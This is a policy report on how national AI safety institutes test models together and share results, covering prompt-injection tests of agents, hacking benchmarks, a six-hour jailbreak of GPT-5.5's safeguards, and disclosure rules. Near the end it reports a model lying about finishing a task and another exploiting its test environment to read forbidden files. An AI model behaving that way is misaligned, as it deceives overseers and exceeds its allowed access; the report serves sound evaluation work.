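A pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent that ignored a planted instruction could still fail by refusing its innocent task, and sometimes the agents couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in some execution failure. The Canadian team noticed the opposite effect in Farsi, where the smaller agent resisted planted instructions better than it did in English. The team suspected that the agent was worse at following any instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's, and expected safety in Farsi to fall as agents became more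 capable. France concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each type of task.

The teams did not even report the same English baseline. The Canadian section gives the larger agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French section gives 60%, possibly because one team left out tasks that nobody could grade. That gap is as large as some of the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

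Tools also made translation harder. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent couldn't find the person. An institute that didn't read the transcripts might have blamed the agent.

This time two models acted as judges, and human reviewers worked without seeing their verdicts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In most languages the judges were too lenient. One task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified it as an ordinary request. But in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the reviewers, so an institute couldn't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

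### What moved the hacking scores

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking strand on two downloadable models, which the published results call Model E and Model F. They first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups matched. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The institutes then divided up the tests, which changed one setting at a time.

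The choice of benchmark mattered most. With standard prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode, a set of 79 easier puzzles, but only 10.5% of Cybench. Model F solved 56.5% of Intercode and 8.2% of Cybench. An institute that tested Model E on Intercode and another that tested it on Cybench could honestly give their governments very different accounts of its hacking ability.

Many other settings had less effect than the participants expected. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from new prompts or from removing one of the agents' tools. When the agents lost their tool for running Python programs, they usually found another way to run them. But on Intercode this multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. Two institutes with slightly different setups might therefore agree on the score but differ greatly on how many tokens a successful attack uses.

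Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it wasted most of any extra tokens it was given. After about five attempts, further attempts did not noticeably reduce the uncertainty. The participants warned that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit. An institute testing a model from late 2026 would need to repeat this experiment before adopting the limit.

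Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, did affect one model's scores. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its starting value between the lowest and highest settings. The closing recommendations and UK AISI's summary attribute the decline to Model F, but the detailed analysis clearly points to Model E. The error matters little here because both models are old and anonymous, but it shows why institutes that compare results need the underlying data as well as the summary.

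Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Agents also failed to download files that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Another institute with better internet access on its test machines could have reported higher scores for the same models.

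The hacking strand shows how much scores depend on particular choices, which an institute needs to know to state its uncertainty accurately. It is weaker evidence about whether the three institutes would agree if each planned and ran a whole test alone. The pilot is still the clearest public evidence on that question, though it had three small teams and easy questions.

### Tests by pairs of institutes

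The American and British institutes have worked together to test models before their public release. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the o1 work as a joint evaluation.

The technical report from NIST (2024) covers the US institute's hacking tests in separate chapters on method and results, so readers can tell which figures came from the US institute. It also explains how its authors presented uncertainty and reviewed transcripts. If each institute runs its own tests, the two can test more in the short time before a release, but they may have no second measurement to check the first.

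A second measurement matters less when the institutes are looking for flaws. OpenAI says that its work with CAISI and UK AISI has included security tests of whole products and joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. If one team finds a way around a safeguard and the other doesn't, the safeguard still has a flaw. The developer can repeat the attack and fix the flaw without checking whether the two teams' scores agree.

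The two institutes' most recent known joint test is the July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The AI Security Institute summarized the result as a ranking, with Kimi K3 behind the leading American models in hacking. A ranking can stay the same despite differences in method that would make scores hard to compare, as long as those differences affect every model about equally. For example, a short time limit might lower all the scores without changing the order, but it would be unfair to a model that usually needed more time than the others.

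Other pairs of institutes have begun testing together. Singapore AISI reports a joint evaluation with South Korea in which agents handled private data in 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. The agents sometimes finished the job correctly but mishandled the data. An institute that graded only the finished work would have passed agents that an institute also reading the steps would have failed.

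The two institutes can jointly test a model before release only if both have access to it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, the press reported that Washington had dropped its request to keep such models from the British. These reports make further joint tests more likely, but neither company has to take part.

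### What the Network agreed in February 2026

After three of these exercises, the Network turned some of the lessons into shared advice. The list UK AISI published in February 2026 has eight points of agreement, including that before a test, evaluators should state its purpose and decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. Making that choice before the pilot would have explained the gap between its reading scores.

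Evaluators should design the test so that its results hold up outside the laboratory, and check its quality while it runs, for example by reading transcripts. They should describe each evaluation separately, with its uncertainty and enough detail for others to repeat it, and make the main findings clear to people without technical training. Finally, they should consider different languages and cultures.

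NIST called the consensus "preliminary", and members left five questions open. They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They also did not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

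A common report form could make results easier to compare by requiring every institute to say whether its ± means one standard error or two. Without one, a reader of the pilot has to work out what ± means from the number of questions.

Members have since proposed answers to some of these questions. UK AISI describes a French paper that advises evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with light tests and go further only if those find something. Singapore's paper on whole systems recommends realistic test environments and a mix of fixed rules, model judges and human graders. These are the views of individual institutes, which the Network has not adopted as common practice.

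### The July 2026 document

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first full guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to treat how they score answers separately from how they obtain them. Scoring should always follow the same criteria, because otherwise a comparison may only show differences between graders. Prompts and settings can vary if the goal is to see what each model can do at its best. By this rule, the reason the pilot's reading scores differed was acceptable, but the reason its math scores differed was not.

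The document's strictest rule is that evaluators should leave out of the final score any questions they used to improve their prompts, since the prompts may fit those questions too well. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the remaining material and keeping the other 20–30% for the final test.

Setting questions aside for the final test helps keep the score from being too high but makes it less precise. On a 200-question benchmark, about 50 questions might remain for the final test. If the model scored 60% on them, the expanded uncertainty would be about 14 points, compared with 7 for the whole benchmark. The document therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more. Institutes that want a paired comparison would also have to agree to set aside the same questions before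 anyone starts tuning.

Much of the advice concerns records. Evaluators should save the full transcripts and note the exact model version, the version of the test code and whether the safeguards were on. They should also name the company whose servers ran the model, because two providers can run the same model in ways that change what it can do. These records give a foreign institute a fair chance of finding the cause of a disagreement, as the three teams did in 2024.

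The document also requires evaluators to check a model judge against human graders on a representative sample. Given the results in Japanese, this may be its most valuable requirement, though it doesn't set a limit on acceptable disagreement.

To catch a broken setup, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. They should also check results that match, because an institute that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer may reproduce the developer's mistakes.

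The Network took its three principles for designing a test from NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's draft on benchmark tests: results should be comparable, reflect real use and not cost too much. The document also points to CAISI's research on cheating and to a paper that CAISI and UK AISI wrote together on reading transcripts. Britain supplied much of the advice on capability elicitation, including the protocol behind the three-way split of questions. (NIST's draft calls elicitation "performance optimization".)

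The document sets no rule for deciding whether two results agree. Institutes following it can report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, so the ± in their results can mean different things. Interpreting results is also outside its scope. Evaluators would have to add a test of agreement themselves, such as the $E$ score or a paired analysis.

The document covers existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and tests of agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. The common guidance therefore suits the math and reading tests of 2024 much better than the safeguard and agent tests the Network ran in 2025.

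It also excludes studies of human uplift, for which it refers readers to advice from RAND. If the Network takes up the subject, it could start from the US institute's November 2026 draft on uplift.

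## What can the institutes not share, and what happens when one falls silent?

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should save the transcripts, settings and detailed results that a foreign institute would need to trace a disagreement. But an institute often can't share these records, because developers, security agencies and evaluators each withhold some of them. An institute that wants to share more may therefore need several permissions.

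### Trade secrets and contracts

Developers restrict what institutes can share about unreleased models. Testers learn what a model can do, roughly when it will be released and how its safeguards work, all of which would be useful to competitors. Even the 2024 memorandum between the United States and Britain makes sharing subject to the institutes' contracts.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why an institute would be careful even under a loosely worded contract. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so a company that saw its secrets spread could tell the institute less. She advises the American and British institutes not to share results on a model with the Network before the model is released, though they might share them with a trusted ally. After release, she recommends deciding case by case.

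Sharing is easier after a model's release, but waiting until then doesn't help a government that wants to prepare for it. An institute could instead negotiate permission in advance, through an agreement with the developer that names the partners and lists what they may receive, such as the severity of a flaw and whether the developer has fixed it.

CAISI had a chance to do this when it renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST has only summarized the terms, so it is unclear whether they allow the British to see anything. A developer can also avoid the problem by sending its results to a foreign institute itself.

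### Classified findings

Scientists at the institute can't decide on their own to share a classified result. That decision belongs to the government, and President Trump's June order classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

Allies know little about the White House's voluntary AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to set rules for government access to models up to 30 days before release, including nondisclosure requirements. Some "trusted partners" would also get early access, but it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

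Governments can share some secret findings through intelligence channels. Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes alliance, but the other six would need separate arrangements. Reports sent this way may also never reach the scientists who could repeat the test.

American intelligence agencies partly solve this problem for their own reports by sometimes putting a less sensitive summary below a "tear line" so that they can pass it to more readers. The institute could summarize a classified test the same way, giving the model's general level of ability and its scores on public benchmarks, but the agencies running the classified process would have to approve the summary.

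### Questions that lose their value

Evaluators keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. They can also mark published tests with "canary strings", unusual sequences of characters that make the tests easier to detect in training data, but developers may still miss copies.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from July 2026, recommends keeping back part of every benchmark. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the public and secret parts. Suppose an institute publishes 200 questions and keeps another 200 of equal difficulty. A later model gets 80% of the public ones right and 68% of the secret ones. With a 95% margin of error, the gap is

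$$0.80-0.68\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\frac{0.68\times0.32}{200}}\approx0.12\pm0.085$$

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the model has probably trained on the public questions or close copies. If the institute had withheld only 50 questions, the margin of error would have been about 14 points, and the same gap would have been weak evidence. Developers can also use released questions to generate similar training material, which the Canadian institute gives as another reason to withhold a large share of them.

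Sharing the secret questions with partners makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. It is safer for partners to send the model to the institute that holds the questions and get back a score. This works well with downloadable models, although the partners have to trust that institute's grading. When a company owns the questions, as Scale AI does with DualChem, the company has to agree too.

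### Details that would help an attacker

Evaluators and developers also withhold instructions for getting around safeguards. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, is a good example of how to report such a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, and experts needed six hours to develop it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

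Evaluators can usually say more after a developer has fixed a flaw, unless the same attack works on other companies' models. Flaws in downloadable models are harder to disclose safely. A developer can't repair copies that people already have, so a detailed account of how to misuse one could help attackers for years. Thurnherr also warns that the methods evaluators use to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone who wants to use it.

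### What selective disclosure would look like

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to withhold specific details only when publishing them could enable misuse or spoil a test, an approach it calls "selective disclosure". At a minimum, evaluators should explain the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

How much detail to give depends on the audience. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details to repair the model. Suppose an institute tests an American model's hacking ability before release. The table sorts the institute's report by audience, using Thurnherr's advice on timing.

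| Part of the report | Who could see it | What everyone else could get |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, general method and grading rules | Public | – |
| The institute's ties to the developer | Public | – |
| Model version, settings, scores and uncertainty | Public after release; partners earlier if the developer agrees | – |
| Results for each question, without its text | Partners | Overall scores |
| Transcripts | Partners repeating the test, with dangerous passages removed | Counts of test errors and cheating |
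| Wording of a successful jailbreak | Developer and a few vetted partners | Its severity, the effort it took and whether the fix worked |
| Secret test questions | Withheld | How experts wrote and checked them, with invented examples |
| Classified findings | Withheld, except from cleared officials | An approved summary |
| Model weights and training methods | Withheld | – |

The two sources disagree most about jailbreaks. The Canadian institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could receive jailbreak methods securely. Thurnherr would share detailed test methods only case by case, and she considers the Network the wrong place for detailed reports of security breaches at developers. Her caution makes sense because the Network's ten members have very different resources. An institute about to test the same model has a good reason to see the attack, but the others usually need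 only a description.

Canada also has more to gain from openness than the United States does. Its institute has an agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere but depends on others for most information about the leading American models. Even so, the American institute could meet most of the Canadian minimum without revealing trade secrets.

### A regulator among the members

The EU AI Office takes part in the Network as a scientific body and also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. A flaw that the US institute reported to the whole Network could therefore lead to an inquiry and a fine.

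Thurnherr notes that a government institute may not know what to ask a company for. With a tip from the US institute, the AI Office would know, even if the shared result never served as formal evidence. This is what a developer would fear. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but the Commission can still act on what it learns.

The added risk to developers may be modest, since the Commission can already demand information and test models itself. A company's lawyers would still prefer that another government didn't help it. The US institute could reassure them by discussing methods with all ten members but sharing results on named models only with partners the developer has accepted. The Commission could also promise not to use what it hears in the Network, but officials would find that promise hard to keep if they learned of a serious danger.

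### An institute that also promotes American AI

The US institute's goals create another kind of doubt about its reports. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI. One was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI", and another was to track strategic competition with China. A Korean or Kenyan official choosing between an American and a Chinese model has to keep these goals in mind when reading CAISI's reports.

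Publishing the flaws of Chinese models while reporting those of American models privately would give readers a distorted picture, even if every figure in those reports is correct. The goals could also discourage partners from sharing their own findings, because a foreign institute that found flaws in an American model might wonder whether Washington would treat them as a safety problem or a threat to exports.

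The Canadian advice on conflicts of interest would help here. CAISSI could state in each report that it has a duty to support American AI abroad and explain why it chose to publish the assessment. Other members should do the same, since Britain, for example, also wants its AI companies to grow.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. That is reasonable for methods and technical disputes, but Britain depends on American companies, and therefore on the American government, for access to the newest models.

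### Why measurement may still be common ground

Governments can agree on a measurement without agreeing on what to do about it. If two institutes find that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, one government can restrict the model and the other can allow it without disputing the result. Thurnherr similarly writes that each country may want to decide for itself how much risk to accept, but that countries can discuss how likely a harmful event is using common evidence.

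The best argument for the Network's narrow focus is probably that the EU and the United States would have little reason to stay in the same group if membership required a common policy.

An institute still makes a political choice when it decides what to measure, for example if it counts Chinese Communist Party narratives but never examines an American model for political bias. Members can leave such subjects out of their joint work, but then the Network can't help governments that care about them.

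Too much agreement on methods is also a risk. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid repeating one another's work and so fail to catch mistakes. If all ten used the same flawed test, their matching results would look like confirmation. Partners therefore have a reason to want several institutes, including the American one, to test independently.

### What partners lose, and what they can replace

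Officials reportedly halted CAISI's public assessments in June 2026. Its partners mainly lost the prospect of a public second opinion on the newest American models from an institute that can draw on the NSA and the Energy Department.

Unpublished results can also leave partners with outdated methods. In the Network's 2025 hacking tests, doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt barely improved performance. But OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 reports that UK AISI found performance kept improving up to its limits of 50 million tokens for narrow tasks and 100 million for simulated networks. An institute that kept the old limit could badly underestimate a new model. Partners can correct that mistake because OpenAI published the British finding, but a similar American finding wouldn't help them if nobody released it.

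Partners can replace American tools and methods fairly easily. NIST's draft on benchmark tests is public, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Britain's Inspect. Any institute with enough computing power can test downloadable Chinese models. It is harder for partners to test an American model that runs only on its developer's servers.

UK AISI is the obvious substitute there, but September 2026 showed how easily Washington could shut it out. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to UK AISI while giving access to similar American organizations.

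On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly among the officials who halted CAISI's public assessments. People in that office could therefore influence both what CAISI published and what UK AISI, its main substitute, could test.

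News of the reversal came on October 11. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

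The US government can also block foreign testers from using models that are already on sale. In June, its temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in effect barred all foreign users, according to ITPro. An institute abroad would have needed an exception to use models that American customers could use.

Canada has started to build links that don't depend on the US government. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* lists the agreement with Cohere and a $1 million partnership with UK AISI on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. In the UK government's earlier *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, UK AISI promised to share its priority access to government computing for joint research. These arrangements give Canada computing and expertise, but only American developers can provide their unreleased models.

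Private evaluators can fill part of the gap. Apollo Research, a British firm, found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published this unflattering result in its own document. But a private firm needs the developer's permission, as an institute does, and it can't consult classified intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do.

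Outsiders with no access can still study what developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research center, does this for Anthropic's June models. It compares their system card, the technical report that comes with a model, with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not test the models. Such a review can find missing information but not a flaw that the developer missed.

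### Do the developers' documents show that CAISI found nothing?

Transformer found that the mid-2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic credited vulnerabilities to UK AISI and none to CAISI. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with that finding, since three headings name UK AISI and none names CAISI. However, only one of the three concerns tests of safeguards, while the others cover alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The headings alone also can't rule out a mention of CAISI in the section on hacking ability, where its work would most naturally belong, because that section's heading names no outside tester.

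OpenAI's April document on GPT-5.5 includes a heading for a CAISI hacking evaluation beside the British one, so OpenAI had acknowledged CAISI's testing only three months before the GPT-5.6 card. CAISI's public assessments halted between the two documents. The halt may have made OpenAI or CAISI more cautious about publishing results, but nobody has confirmed this.

Developers can also leave out a credit by accident. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the company added a contribution from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit unrelated to CAISI, two days after publication.

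A later case is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports in its September card for Mythos 5.1 that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and did not name the partner. The partner was probably not UK AISI, which reportedly hadn't received the model, but it could have been CAISI, another government body or a private firm.

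These documents are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws CAISI finds. They are better evidence of its visibility, since a scientist in Tokyo or Paris who reads them learns much more about British work than American work.

### Could the findings still arrive in private?

CAISI's findings may still reach the people who most need them. According to NIST's March briefing, agreements like CAISI's memorandum with UK AISI can be used to share evaluation results confidentially. The two institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 about six weeks after news of the halt, so their scientists were evidently still exchanging data.

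When an institute finds a flaw in a safeguard, a private report to the developer may be enough. Once the developer fixes the flaw, users in every country are safer, even if no one publishes the finding. Publishing the details before the fix would make users less safe.

Private exchange is less useful for decisions made outside that small circle. The British may not be free to pass an American finding to the Network's other members, and a minister who receives a confidential warning can't easily cite it in parliament. A hospital in Singapore choosing between two models would never see either. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tested a model and found nothing, found a flaw that the developer fixed, or never tested the model.
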